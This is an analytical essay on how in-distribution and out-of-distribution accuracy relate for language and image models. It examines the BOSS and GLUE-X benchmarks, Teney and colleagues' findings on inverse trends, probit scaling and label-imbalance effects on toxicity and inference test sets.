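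The team removed by hand some points they judged to be outliers, fitted lines, and classified the plots by the direction and bend of the trend. They did not set a numerical test for the types, so the benchmark depends on their judgement in borderline cases such as sentiment.

### The results for each task

| Task | Training set | OOD test sets | Shape | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | Type I | 3 |
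| Named entities | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | Type I | 3 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | Type I | 2 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Inverse correlation | 1 |
| Inference | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | Type III | 3 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | Type II | 3 |

Eight of the 15 pairs are Type I, three are Type II, three are Type III and one is an inverse correlation. The straight rising line of Type I is the most common shape even on test sets chosen for their difficulty, but it describes only just over half of the pairs.

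**Named-entity recognition** gives the clearest lines. All three lie below the diagonal, with CoNLL (news) closest and WNUT (social media) furthest away. The lines should start near the origin, because a model that finds no names scores 0 on every dataset. If they do, dividing the fully trained model's OOD score by its ID score of 79.9 gives rough slopes of 0.86 for CoNLL, 0.60 for E-NER (legal text) and 0.57 for WNUT. A gain of 10 F1 points on Wikipedia would then correspond to a gain of about 8.6 points on news and 5.7 on social media.

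**Sentiment** plots all show two rising lines. The shallower line starts at about 60 percent accuracy on Amazon and mostly fits the small T5. The steeper one starts at about 85 percent and fits the base and large models. Yuan and colleagues count all three sentiment pairs as Type I because both lines rise. A reader who ignored model size, though, would see a slow rise up to about 85 percent and a faster one after it, which matches their description of Type II. Counting the three pairs as Type II would make the tally five Type I pairs and six Type II.

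Suppose a company with a dozen sentiment models fits a line to the small ones. If the slope depends on model size, that line will underestimate how much tweet scores rise with review scores once the company moves to larger models.

**Toxicity detection** is the only task with two shapes. On Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, the points follow a shallow rising line. In-distribution accuracy on Civil Comments spans up to 80 percentage points, while the vertical axis for Implicit Hate runs only from 40 to 65 percent. The slope for Implicit Hate can therefore hardly exceed 0.3, about a third of the rough figure for CoNLL. "Type I" includes both CoNLL, where in-distribution gains mostly carry over, and Implicit Hate, where most of them are lost.

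On AdvCivil, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, along two separate lines in the plot. The team's explanation is that a model relies more on spurious cues as its ID accuracy grows, and the alterations to the comments remove those cues. In one table, the fully fine-tuned model scores 87.2 on Civil Comments and 57.5 on AdvCivil. In another, where the same model is the baseline for larger ones, it scores 88.6 and 50.7, so a gain of 1.4 points on ordinary comments goes with a loss of 6.8 on altered ones. For a site whose users disguise insults with typos, the model with the best score on ordinary comments would be a poor choice of filter.

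Yuan and colleagues call this pair, one of 15, an outlier, but it is the one where the task does not predict the shape. The same models, trained on the same comments, give a rising line on tweets and a falling line on altered comments.

**Natural language inference** shows a V-shaped relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on all three pairs. On ANLI, OOD accuracy falls gently and then climbs more steeply, while on ContractNLI and WANLI it falls steeply and then climbs gently. The team does not report the ID accuracy at the turning points.

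The size of the V also varies. On WANLI, accuracies range from about 20 to over 60 percent, so the recovery takes models from below chance to well above it. On ANLI, the vertical axis runs only from 28 to 38 percent, around the 33 percent that guessing would give, which raises the question of whether the differences are measured reliably. Even the fully trained model scores below 40 percent on ANLI and ContractNLI, so a model on the rising side of those plots may still not be useful.

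The best single argument for the view that the task determines the shape is that three test sets with little in common all produce a V. One is adversarial, one is GPT-3 text, and one consists of contracts that are on average almost 90 times as long as the premises in MNLI.

**Question answering** shows the Type II pattern on all three pairs. The bend is sharpest on SearchQA, whose quiz questions come with long passages from a search engine, and smoothest on NewsQA. The fully trained model also does worst on SearchQA and best on NewsQA, but three cases are too few to establish that harder shifts have sharper bends. Some of the bend may come from plotting plain F1 scores instead of using the probit scale.

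### Training methods that aim at robustness

A forecast based on the task would be less useful if changing the training method could easily move models off the trend. Yuan and colleagues tested five methods on the same datasets. EDA adds altered copies of the training sentences, with words swapped, deleted or replaced. FreeLB trains the model on inputs shifted slightly in the direction most likely to cause an error. Focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the model, and label smoothing discourages overconfident predictions. An ensemble method trains the model alongside a second model that has learned known biases of the dataset, so that the main model is less likely to learn them.

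None of the methods reliably beat ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB did best, scoring higher than fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 OOD sets, but its average gain across all 15 was only 0.9 points. Focal loss had opposite effects within a single task, raising the score on E-NER from 48.0 to 50.5 and lowering it on CoNLL from 69.1 to 61.0. The ensemble method raised the SemEval score by five points, but its accuracy on Amazon reviews fell from 90.9 to 50.7.

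The toxicity results partly follow the falling line. Ordinary fine-tuning, focal loss, label smoothing and FreeLB score 87.2, 87.1, 86.7 and 85.6 on Civil Comments and 57.5, 57.7, 57.8 and 63.6 on AdvCivil, so the AdvCivil scores rise as the Civil Comments scores fall. Most of the difference among these four methods comes from FreeLB, and the ensemble method breaks the pattern with 83.0 and 47.0. EDA's results are not further evidence, because its four toxicity scores match those of ordinary fine-tuning to the second decimal, which suggests that the table repeats the baseline.

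These tests compare one finished model per method, so they cannot show whether a method changes the shape of a plot. But they suggest that the usual remedies leave a model near the same point on the plot as ordinary fine-tuning does.

### How far the task decides the shape

In BOSS, four of the five tasks have the same shape on all three of their test sets. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose someone dealt the 15 shapes (eight Type I, three Type II, three Type III and one inverse) to the 15 pairs at random. The number of possible deals is

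15! / (8! × 3! × 3! × 1!) = 900,900

Four tasks come out uniform only if one task gets all the Type II shapes (5 choices), another gets all the Type III shapes (4 choices), and one of the remaining three gets the inverse correlation (3 choices) on any of its three test sets (3 choices). That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 deals, or 1 in 5,005.

The calculation shows that shapes cluster by task, but not that the task causes them. The three plots for each task also share a training set, models and horizontal coordinates, so a peculiarity in any of these would appear in all three. For example, if many of the weak MNLI models happened to share an unusual behavior, it could bend the plots for ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI together. For testing whether the task causes the shape, BOSS therefore has closer to five independent observations than 15.

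Several other things change along with the task. Entity recognition is the only task with DeBERTa models, question answering is the only one with soft prompts, and both use a version of F1 while the other tasks use accuracy. Each task also has only one training set, so a V on all three inference pairs could come from inference in general or from MNLI in particular. Repeating the experiment with a second training set for each task would help separate these explanations. For inference, the team's list of candidates includes SNLI, with 549,361 training examples, and WANLI, with 102,884, both of which use the same three labels as MNLI.

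Earlier results count against the strongest version of this view, that the task alone determines the shape. Miller, Krauth and colleagues tested SQuAD leaderboard models, which do the same task as BOSS's question-answering models and were also trained on SQuAD. Yet the leaderboard models' scores on New York Times articles lie close to a straight line, not on a slow-then-fast curve like BOSS's. Results for natural language inference conflict in the same way, since the scores of Yang and colleagues' 19 models lie close to a line and those of BOSS's models form a V.

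Defenders of the task view can answer that those studies used milder shifts, which the discarded SQuAD Shifts score of 89.0 supports. But the shape would then depend on the test set as well as the task, as the AdvCivil results also imply. The studies also differ in their models. The leaderboard entries and Yang and colleagues' 19 models were all finished systems, and none of the 19 scored below 81.9 percent on MNLI, whereas BOSS's MNLI plots start at about 30 percent. If the V turns somewhere below 80 percent, a study of only finished models would cover only its rising half and report a line.

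## The view that the shape depends on which models are compared

Yang and colleagues compared fully trained models on natural language inference and found a line, while Yuan and colleagues included barely trained ones and found a V. The two results can be reconciled if a plot's shape depends as much on the models in it as on the pair of datasets. Teney and colleagues, who make the main case for this view, argue that earlier studies found rising lines nearly everywhere partly because they sampled too narrow a range of models.

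An invented example shows how much it can matter which models are compared. A team trains three networks and scores each one after one, two and three epochs (passes through the training data). Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

| Network | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 80 | 91, 78 | 92, 76 |
| B | 93, 86 | 94, 84 | 95, 82 |
| C | 96, 92 | 97, 90 | 98, 88 |

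Within each network, every extra point of ID accuracy goes with a loss of two points of OOD accuracy, so r is −1. Across all nine points, the products of the distances from the two means sum to 96, the squared ID distances to 60 and the squared OOD distances to 240, so

r = 96 / √(60 × 240) = 0.8

If the team plots only the versions after three epochs, the points lie exactly on a rising line. All of these plots are correct. The team can use the plot of final versions to choose a network and the plot for a single network to decide when to stop training.

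### Reversals within a single network

Teney and colleagues looked for such patterns in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found no line. They started from ten copies of DenseNet-121, an image network, which the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. In each copy they froze everything except the last layer, which computes the answer from the features the other layers extract, and retrained it from ten random starts for 1 to 10 epochs. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers, all trained in the ordinary way to minimise average error.

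Ordinary training tends to produce similar classifiers, so they also used a method that forces classifiers to differ. It trains 24 last layers side by side on the same features and minimises

classification loss + 10 × similarity

To compute the similarity, the method finds every classifier's gradient for each training image. The gradient lists how much the classifier's top score would change with each feature. The method then adds up the dot products of the gradients for every pair of classifiers. Two classifiers that rely on the same features have a large dot product, so minimising the sum pushes them towards different features. Repeating this for every combination of network, seed and training length gave 24,000 more classifiers.

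Teney and colleagues plotted each of the ten networks separately. Among the ordinary classifiers, varying the random initialization of the last layer made little difference, but varying the number of epochs made OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose in nearly every plot. Some of these trends are visible only in enlarged plots because the ID accuracies span such a narrow range. The deliberately diverse classifiers cover a much wider range and make the fall obvious. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy, reaches a peak and then falls, the reverse of the V in BOSS.

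They then redrew the data as an earlier study might have done, keeping only the ordinary classifiers trained for 10 epochs and putting all ten networks in one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported in a large study of fine-tuned image models. The new plot includes only one stage of training, and the networks differ so much in overall OOD accuracy that smaller trends within each network would be hard to see anyway.

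This experiment shows that reversals occur on data not designed to fool a model, and that a common way of plotting results hides them. It can't show how common reversals are, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. The diverse classifiers show what a last layer on these features can do, but ordinary training would rarely produce them. The diversity method requires so much computation that Teney and colleagues knew of no one who had applied it to whole networks.

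Sanyal and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using satellite images with some wrong labels. Models that trained until they fitted the wrong labels gave a falling line, while models that stopped training before that point, for example through early stopping, gave a rising line. The data were the same in both cases, so the difference in shape came from the models.

### Five more datasets and some published results

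Teney and colleagues next tested five other datasets, which they picked without knowing what patterns to expect. They left out the diversity method and compared ordinary training with four well-known alternatives: balancing the classes, training on blends of two examples (mixup), a selective version of mixup, and correcting the trained model for changes in how common each label is. For most of the datasets, they ran every method with ten seeds and scored the model after each epoch.

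| Dataset | Task | OOD score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time preprints | Sort abstracts into 172 subjects | Another time period | Clear trade-off |
| Civil Comments | Detect toxic comments | Worst-scoring group | Trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal with frozen features |
| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of bird apart | Worst-scoring group | Inverse |
| Wild-Time yearbooks | Classify portraits as male or female | Another time period | Mostly rising, small trade-off among the best models |
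| Wild-Time hospital records | Predict readmission | Another time period | Mostly rising |

They count the first four as showing inverse correlations to some extent, although the effect is small on the yearbook portraits. For the preprints and the bird photographs, they mark the epochs with the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in every run. The two sets of points are clearly separated, so stopping each run at its best ID score lowers OOD accuracy.

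The Civil Comments result is closest to the BOSS experiments, and its pattern depends on the type of model. When Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a very small language model, ID and OOD scores usually peaked at different epochs. When they instead froze BERT-tiny and trained only a linear classifier on its features, the model with the best ID score also had nearly the best OOD score.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about language. The OOD score for Civil Comments is accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of label and topic, such as toxic comments that mention a particular religion. Those comments come from the same collection as the rest, so the result may not carry over to tweets or GPT-3 text. Comparing training methods also builds in some of the trade-off. A model trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments will probably label more comments toxic.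 This raises accuracy on the toxic groups but lowers overall accuracy, because the model wrongly flags more of the non-toxic comments, which are more common. The trade-offs between epochs of a single run do not have this second problem.

Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns in published work whose authors had not highlighted them. Their main example from language is *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), which compares four ways of modifying the training data for natural language inference. One of them, data filtering, uses an algorithm to discard 90 percent of SNLI and trains on the rest. All four raised average OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and data filtering had the highest OOD and lowest ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues read this as a clear inverse pattern on three inference benchmarks and attribute it to severe shifts. They point out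 that question-answering results from the same work, with milder shifts, show a positive correlation.

Their reading goes somewhat further than the results support. The comparison includes only a handful of models, and none of the four methods helped on the two parts of one benchmark that add distracting text and noise. The methods also change the training data, and they resemble the special training that Taori and colleagues studied in image classifiers, which lifted models above the trend line but lowered their accuracy. The results show that changing the training data can raise OOD accuracy on inference while lowering ID accuracy. They do not show whether ordinarily fine-tuned models with higher SNLI scores do worse elsewhere.

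Another example involves only ordinary fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with different seeds and got similar MNLI scores but widely varying scores on HANS, a test set in which the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. Such pairs are usually labeled entailment in MNLI, but only half the time in HANS. On an ID-OOD plot, these models would form a vertical line, like the Camelyon17 networks.

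### Choosing models by ID score

Miller and colleagues suggested that where ID and OOD accuracy correlate, developers can simplify their work by focusing on a single metric. Wenzel and colleagues advised practitioners to focus on reducing ID error to improve OOD performance. Teney and colleagues reject both as general advice. On the Camelyon17 plots with a peak, reaching the best OOD accuracy requires raising ID accuracy at first and then giving some of it up. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, such as scores on more than one distribution and predictions on representative examples.

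They also criticise studies whose design rules out finding an inverse correlation. One study of image networks kept only the models with the best ID accuracy. Another tuned all its methods for ID accuracy until each reached 98 to 99 percent, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. When ID scores differ by only a point, a plot covers too narrow a range to show much of a trend.

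The criticism applies in part to GLUE-X. Its 19 models have different ID scores, but Yang and colleagues chose each model's settings by ID score. Their straight line for inference therefore comes from comparing different models, each at its best ID setting. This comparison doesn't show whether another setting or an earlier stopping point would have given any of them a better OOD score.

To follow the advice, a company with a dozen sentiment models and no labelled tweets would have to label some. With 300 randomly chosen tweets, the margin of error for a model that gets about 80 percent right is roughly 4.5 points either way. That sample is large enough to show that the best model on reviews is ten points worse on tweets, but not to rank models of similar quality.

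### Language models compared at equal ID performance

The broadest language evidence for this view comes from Liu and colleagues, who were testing a different idea. Earlier work had suggested that models which need fewer training examples to reach a given ID score are also more robust. Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets for sentiment, inference and question answering, using three changes to a model that make it learn from fewer examples:

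- fine-tuning it with a prompt, so that it answers by filling in a blank in a sentence
- using a larger model, from BERT-tiny with two layers to BERT-large with 24
- pretraining it on more text, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word)

For each version, they drew a curve of OOD score against ID score and compared the curves at equal ID scores. If two versions follow the same curve, the change between them only moves a model along that curve. If the curves differ, a pooled plot mixes two trends, and its shape depends on how many points each version contributes. The table shows how each change affected the average OOD score at equal ID scores.

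| Change | Sentiment | Inference | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Higher with little training data | Higher with little training data | Not tested |
| Larger BERT | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| More pretraining text | Higher | Higher | About the same |

The advantage of prompts shrank as the training set grew, and had essentially disappeared by about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000 for inference. Models that answered from a prompt without fine-tuning lay on or below the curve for prompt-based fine-tuning, so they were no more robust. Awadalla and colleagues had found an advantage for such models in question answering, a task that Liu and colleagues could not test with prompts.

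In the BOSS sentiment plots, the small T5 follows a shallower line than the base and large versions. Liu and colleagues likewise found that BERT's size changes the average trend for sentiment analysis, but not for inference or question answering. Two teams with different models and datasets therefore found that pooling models of different sizes mixes trends in sentiment analysis. Pooling several sizes of BERT in one plot is less likely to mislead for inference and question answering.

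Some dataset pairs differ from the average. Prompts did not improve robustness for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, even with few training examples. More pretraining text did not help question answering on average, but it did help models trained on SQuAD and tested on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

The most striking exception is SST-2 to IMDb, where larger BERT models did better on sentences but not on paragraphs. The larger models are therefore less robust on this pair, because their higher ID scores should have brought higher OOD scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the flat trend to length, since a model fine-tuned on single sentences has to cope with much longer texts and extra size does not help it do so. This is plausible, but they did not separate length from the other differences between the two datasets. Averaged over the sentiment pairs, larger models were more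 robust, the opposite of the result on this pair.

Comparing models at equal ID scores is a good way to test whether a change shifts the trend, because it removes the advantage of being a better model. But Liu and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best ID score, a practice Teney and colleagues criticise. If OOD accuracy on IMDb peaked early in fine-tuning and then fell, Liu and colleagues' curves would not show it.

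### The case for pooling

People who have to pick a model usually choose among finished models of different designs and sizes, each trained to do well on ID data, rather than among a thousand retrained last layers of one network. A plot that pools many ordinary models describes that choice, so a defender of the straight line can accept everything Teney and colleagues found within single networks and still use the line fitted to the pooled models.

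There is good evidence that lines fitted across different pretrained models are useful for language tasks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* covers 11 pretrained models, from OPT-125M to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and two of its descendants. After fine-tuning, they fell on one line for MNLI to SNLI and one for each of the four SQuAD Shifts test sets. Predictions from these models' agreement rates were off by an average of 2.9 percent on SNLI and 3.6 percent on the Amazon questions. With only repeated runs of a single pretrained model, the errors were 11.7 and 6.3 percent. The two experiments also predict scores for different models, so pooling may not account for the whole improvement.

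Pooling also produces a linear trend on data where Teney and colleagues found trade-offs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 710 language models on Civil Comments and tested them on comments about other demographic groups. Pearson's r between probit-scaled ID and OOD accuracy was 0.98. For 944 image models on Camelyon17, it was 0.99 with one hospital as the OOD set and 0.80 with another.

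Their rank correlations are weaker. Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models under the two scores, was 0.90 on Civil Comments, 0.81 for the first hospital and 0.48 for the second. When Pearson correlation is high but rank correlation is low, it is usually because a few weak models at one end lengthen the line, while the order of the better models is much less consistent. A buyer choosing among good models needs to know their order, so the pooled line for the second hospital is less useful than its r of 0.80 suggests.

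They mainly wanted to find out what the average over OOD examples hides. Their method, OODSelect, searches the OOD data for a subset of a chosen size on which ID and OOD accuracy correlate as negatively as possible. They ran the search on 60 percent of the models, used another 20 percent to choose the settings, and measured the result on the rest. On Civil Comments, they found a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 OOD comments on which r was −0.96, compared with 0.98 on random subsets of the same size. So on nearly half the comments, the models that did best on ID data tended to do worst, even though OOD accuracy on the whole set rises steeply with ID accuracy.

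A search designed to find reversals is weak evidence of how often a practitioner would meet one, since nobody receives comments selected in this way. But the reversal also held for models not used in the search, and the search does not always find a large reversed subset. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset was only 6 percent of the data. The Civil Comments result is a reason for caution on sites whose comments differ from the average. If those comments resemble the reversed half, choosing the model with the best ID score would be a mistake, even though the linear fit on the pooled data is nearly perfect.

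A rival explanation attributes the many rising lines to the test data instead of the sample of models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious cues, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they checked still gave a line, which they take as a sign that these datasets do not contain that kind of shift. On their account, testing a wider variety of models on the same data would not be enough, and researchers need different OOD data, such as data from before and after a pandemic.

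Separating the effect of the models from that of the OOD data requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. BOSS's toxicity experiment tests the same models on different OOD sets, and the line rises on tweets and falls on altered comments, so the choice of models can't explain the change in direction. Sanyal and colleagues keep the data fixed and change when training stops. The line again changes direction, and here the choice of OOD data can't be the cause.

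## Are the shapes real or produced by the measurement?

The shape of an ID-OOD plot can also depend on measurement factors such as the scale of the axes, the range of scores, the mix of labels in a test set, and the curve-fitting method. Five such factors affect the shapes that BOSS and GLUE-X report, some far more than others.

### Percentages or probits

The axes alone can create a bend. Suppose accuracies follow an exact line on the probit scale, with slope 1 and intercept −1.3.

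| ID accuracy | Probit of ID accuracy | After subtracting 1.3 | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | −1.30 | 9.7 |
| 70 | 0.52 | −0.78 | 21.9 |
| 80 | 0.84 | −0.46 | 32.3 |
| 90 | 1.28 | −0.02 | 49.3 |
| 95 | 1.64 | 0.34 | 63.5 |

When accuracy is plotted in plain percentages, OOD accuracy rises about 0.6 points per ID point as ID accuracy goes from 50 to 70 percent, and 2.8 points per ID point from 90 to 95 percent. This looks like the slow-then-fast rise that BOSS calls Type II. The bend appears because the best models' ID scores lie at the stretched end of the probit scale, while their OOD scores lie near the middle.

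Yuan and colleagues plotted percentages, and all three of their Type II pairs come from question answering. The next table shows how steep each pair's line would look on plain percentages if the pair followed a probit line of slope 1 through the fully trained model's published scores, which include 93.1 on SQuAD.

| OOD test set | Intercept on the probit scale | OOD gain per ID point, 50 to 80 | OOD gain per ID point, 80 to 93.1 |
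|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | −1.13 | 0.86 | 1.92 |
| AdversarialQA | −1.46 | 0.66 | 1.85 |
| SearchQA | −1.81 | 0.44 | 1.58 |

All three lines would appear to rise slowly and then faster. The slope grows about 3.6-fold on SearchQA and 2.2-fold on NewsQA, so SearchQA would have the sharpest bend and NewsQA the smoothest, which is the order Yuan and colleagues report. This doesn't prove that the reported bends would vanish on the probit scale, because the slope of 1 is an assumption and F1 is not a proportion of right answers, so there is less reason to expect a probit line here. But a steady trend could produce both the bends and their order, without any turning point at which models begin to learn the task.

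Changing the scale can also make a straight line look curved. If OOD F1 were always 0.6 times ID F1, roughly the ratio BOSS reports for named entities in legal text, the models would fall on a perfectly straight line when plotted in percentages. On the probit scale, the slope would be 0.8 between ID scores of 10 and 50 but 0.56 between 50 and 80, so OOD performance would appear to level off.

Probit scaling keeps scores in the same order, so it cannot turn a rise into a fall. The V shapes in inference and the inverse correlation on AdvCivil therefore need another explanation.

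### A narrow range of scores

The main exceptions Yang and colleagues report in GLUE-X are the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. In their discussion, they describe ID and OOD performance on MRPC as inversely correlated, but in their appendix they call the linear correlation "extremely weak" for both tasks.

Their published tables support neither description. Across the 19 fine-tuned models, calculated from those tables in the same way as the earlier example for MNLI:

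MRPC: r = 106.0 / √(76.7 × 405.0) = 0.60

QQP: r = 29.2 / √(6.4 × 261.7) = 0.71

With only 19 models, these values are uncertain. If we treat the models as independent, the 95 percent intervals are about 0.20 to 0.83 for MRPC and 0.38 to 0.88 for QQP, both above zero.

For both tasks, the scatter plots show the average OOD score over the same range as the tables, so the discrepancy does not come from plotting individual test sets. An average could still hide an inverse correlation. The OOD score for MRPC combines QQP and a set of Twitter paraphrases, and the score on one could fall while the average rises. Checking this would require separate scores for the two sets.

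The QQP plot is hard to read because the models' ID scores span less than two points, from 88.63 to 90.59, while their OOD scores span more than 12. For a given slope and scatter, a narrower range of ID scores gives a weaker correlation. The fitted line gains 4.6 OOD points per ID point, and a typical model lies 2.6 points off it. If the ID scores varied as much as they do on MNLI, the same slope and scatter would give r = 0.97. So steep a slope could not continue for long before OOD scores reached their limits, but the example shows how much of the apparent weakness could come from the narrow ID range.

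Yang and colleagues suggest that an inverse correlation can arise when test samples are limited. For MRPC, the ID samples are the limited ones. The whole dataset has 4,076 examples by their count, while its two OOD sets together have more than 420,000. If 400 examples were held out for the ID test, a model with 90 percent accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way. All the models except GPT-2 lie within 5.4 points of one another, so errors of that size could easily change their ranking. Random error in the ID scores pulls a correlation towards zero but does not tend to reverse its sign.

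Paraphrase is still a real exception to the very tight lines found elsewhere in GLUE-X. A typical model is half a point off the line on MNLI and about five times as far off on QQP. The paraphrase results show a rising trend with a lot of scatter.

### Scores close to guessing

On ANLI, BOSS's models score between about 28 and 38 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The test set has 3,200 examples, so a model guessing at random would score between 31.7 and 35.0 percent about 95 percent of the time. BOSS's vertical axis for ANLI covers about three times that range, too much for random error alone if the points reach both ends.

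The differences are small in absolute terms, however. The fully trained model, at 36.2 percent, answered about 90 more questions correctly than a guesser would on average. Models at the left end of the V score about 30 percent on MNLI, so they have learned almost nothing and should score about 33 percent on ANLI as well. The falling arm therefore covers at most the five or so points between guessing and the bottom of the plot.

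The rising arm of the V has better support than the falling arm, which still needs checking. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-3B, a larger T5 with three billion parameters, on all the MNLI data. It scored 90.6 on MNLI and 46.0 on ANLI, against 89.4 and 36.2 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. The ANLI gain of nearly ten points is far outside the margin of error, so at the top end, better MNLI scores go with better ANLI scores.

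A score reliably below 33 percent would mean a model had learned something that systematically gives wrong answers. That is plausible for questions written to fool models, but the published plot does not establish it without margins of error and a check on how often the models chose each label.

### The mix of labels

Accuracy depends on how common each label is as well as on the model's ability. If 92 percent of the comments in a test set are benign, a program that labels every comment benign scores 92 percent.

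Civil Comments, the ID data for BOSS's toxicity task, is close to that case. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) counts 7,671 toxic comments among the 97,320 in the dataset's validation split, or 7.9 percent. BOSS's Civil Comments test set is the same size. Yuan and colleagues say they balanced the labels in their toxicity data, but the matching size strongly suggests that they balanced only the 60,000 training comments. If so, always answering "benign" scores 92.1 on this test, higher than the 87.2 of their fully trained T5.

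Other results in BOSS support the same conclusion. Yuan and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning them on the full training set, including T0-3B, a version of T5 trained to follow written prompts, and LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model from Meta. T0-3B scored 10.6 on Civil Comments, 80.9 on AdvCivil and 38.5 on Implicit Hate. LLaMA-7B, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 89.7, 20.2 and 63.6.

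T0-3B's score of 10.6 percent is far worse than random guessing on a two-label task. It makes sense if T0-3B labeled nearly every comment toxic, and LLaMA's scores make sense if it labeled nearly every comment benign. In that case, the scores would imply that about 80 percent of AdvCivil and about 38 percent of Implicit Hate is toxic. These shares are inferences because Yuan and colleagues do not report the class counts.

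Now imagine, purely as an illustration, a classifier that ignores the text and answers "benign" to a random share q of comments. Its expected scores in percent are

Civil Comments = 7.9 + 84.2q

AdvCivil = 80 − 60q

Implicit Hate = 38 + 24q

As q goes from 0 to 1, the Civil Comments score rises from 8 to 92, the AdvCivil score falls from 80 to 20, and the Implicit Hate score rises from 38 to 62. On an ID-OOD plot, AdvCivil gives a falling line with slope −0.71, and Implicit Hate gives a shallow rising line with slope 0.29 that crosses the diagonal at 50 percent. BOSS's plots look much like this, including the crossing on Implicit Hate. The axes of its AdvCivil plot run from 10 to 90 for ID accuracy and from 20 to 80 for OOD accuracy.

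The table compares the published scores with the predictions of these formulas, shown in brackets. For each model, q is the value that reproduces its Civil Comments score.

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, no examples | 10.6 | 80.9 (78.1) | 38.5 (38.8) |
| T5-3B, no examples | 21.0 | 75.9 (70.6) | 40.7 (41.7) |
| T5-3B, 5-shot fine-tuning | 66.1 | 43.0 (38.5) | 57.6 (54.6) |
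| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 67.7 | 43.7 (37.4) | 57.3 (55.0) |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in prompt | 89.7 | 20.2 (21.7) | 63.6 (61.3) |
| T5, fully fine-tuned | 87.2 | 57.5 (23.5) | 63.8 (60.6) |

The estimated shares come from the T0-3B row and the second LLaMA row, so the formulas' good fit to those rows is partly built in. The three rows in between are a fairer test, and the formulas miss them by at most 6.3 points on AdvCivil and 3.0 on Implicit Hate. The fully fine-tuned T5 beats the text-blind prediction by 34 points on AdvCivil, so it has clearly learned to recognise toxic comments, but it beats the prediction by only three points on Implicit Hate.

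None of the models in the first five rows is in the ID-OOD plots, but the plots probably contain many like them. Yuan and colleagues scored their models from epoch 0 onwards, before any fine-tuning. If a barely trained T5 mostly answers "toxic", as T5-3B does, and moves towards "benign" during training, this change alone would produce both lines. The plots include Civil Comments accuracies as low as 10 percent, which are hard to explain otherwise.

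A similar change could explain the fall among well-trained models. BOSS publishes two sets of scores for the fine-tuned baseline, and the set that is slightly higher on Civil Comments is almost seven points lower on AdvCivil. If the model behind that set flagged 9 fewer of every 100 toxic comments than the other model, and wrongly flagged 2.4 fewer of every 100 benign ones, on both test sets, its score would be about 1.5 points higher on Civil Comments and 6.7 lower on AdvCivil. These are almost exactly the published differences, but the error rates are hypothetical, because the published scores do not show how the errors divide between the labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest growing reliance on spurious cues, which would also fit. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that has become worse at recognising altered insults from one that has become less likely to label any comment toxic.

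This problem affects ToxiGen less. *ToxiGen* (2022) describes a dataset of 274,186 statements, about half of them toxic, but BOSS tests on only 940. T0-3B's score of 44.2 and LLaMA's 59.7 suggest that a little over 40 percent of the 940 are toxic. If so, the text-blind line is almost flat and reaches about 56 percent at the fine-tuned model's Civil Comments accuracy. That model scored 68.8 on ToxiGen, so much of its performance there comes from reading the statements.

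The remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of toxic comments that a model flags and the share of benign comments that it passes. A text-blind classifier flags a share 1 − q of the toxic comments and passes a share q of the benign ones, so its balanced accuracy is always 50 percent. If both axes show balanced accuracy, the lines in the illustration shrink to a single point at (50, 50), and any remaining trend must come from differences in how well models tell the labels apart.

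### Label mix in the inference task

The ContractNLI scores suggest a serious label imbalance, though Yuan and colleagues saw none in the inference datasets and left them as they were. Without fine-tuning, T0-3B and T5-3B both scored exactly 46.29 percent, or 968 of 2,091 examples. Most likely, both gave the same answer every time, and that label makes up 46 percent of the test set. After 5-shot fine-tuning, T5-3B scored 11.24 percent, which suggests that it mostly chose a much rarer label. The T5 model trained with EDA, a method that alters training sentences, scored 46.25 percent, one example fewer than the models without fine-tuning. The ordinary fully trained model scored 37.1 percent, less than it would have scored by always giving the 46 percent label.

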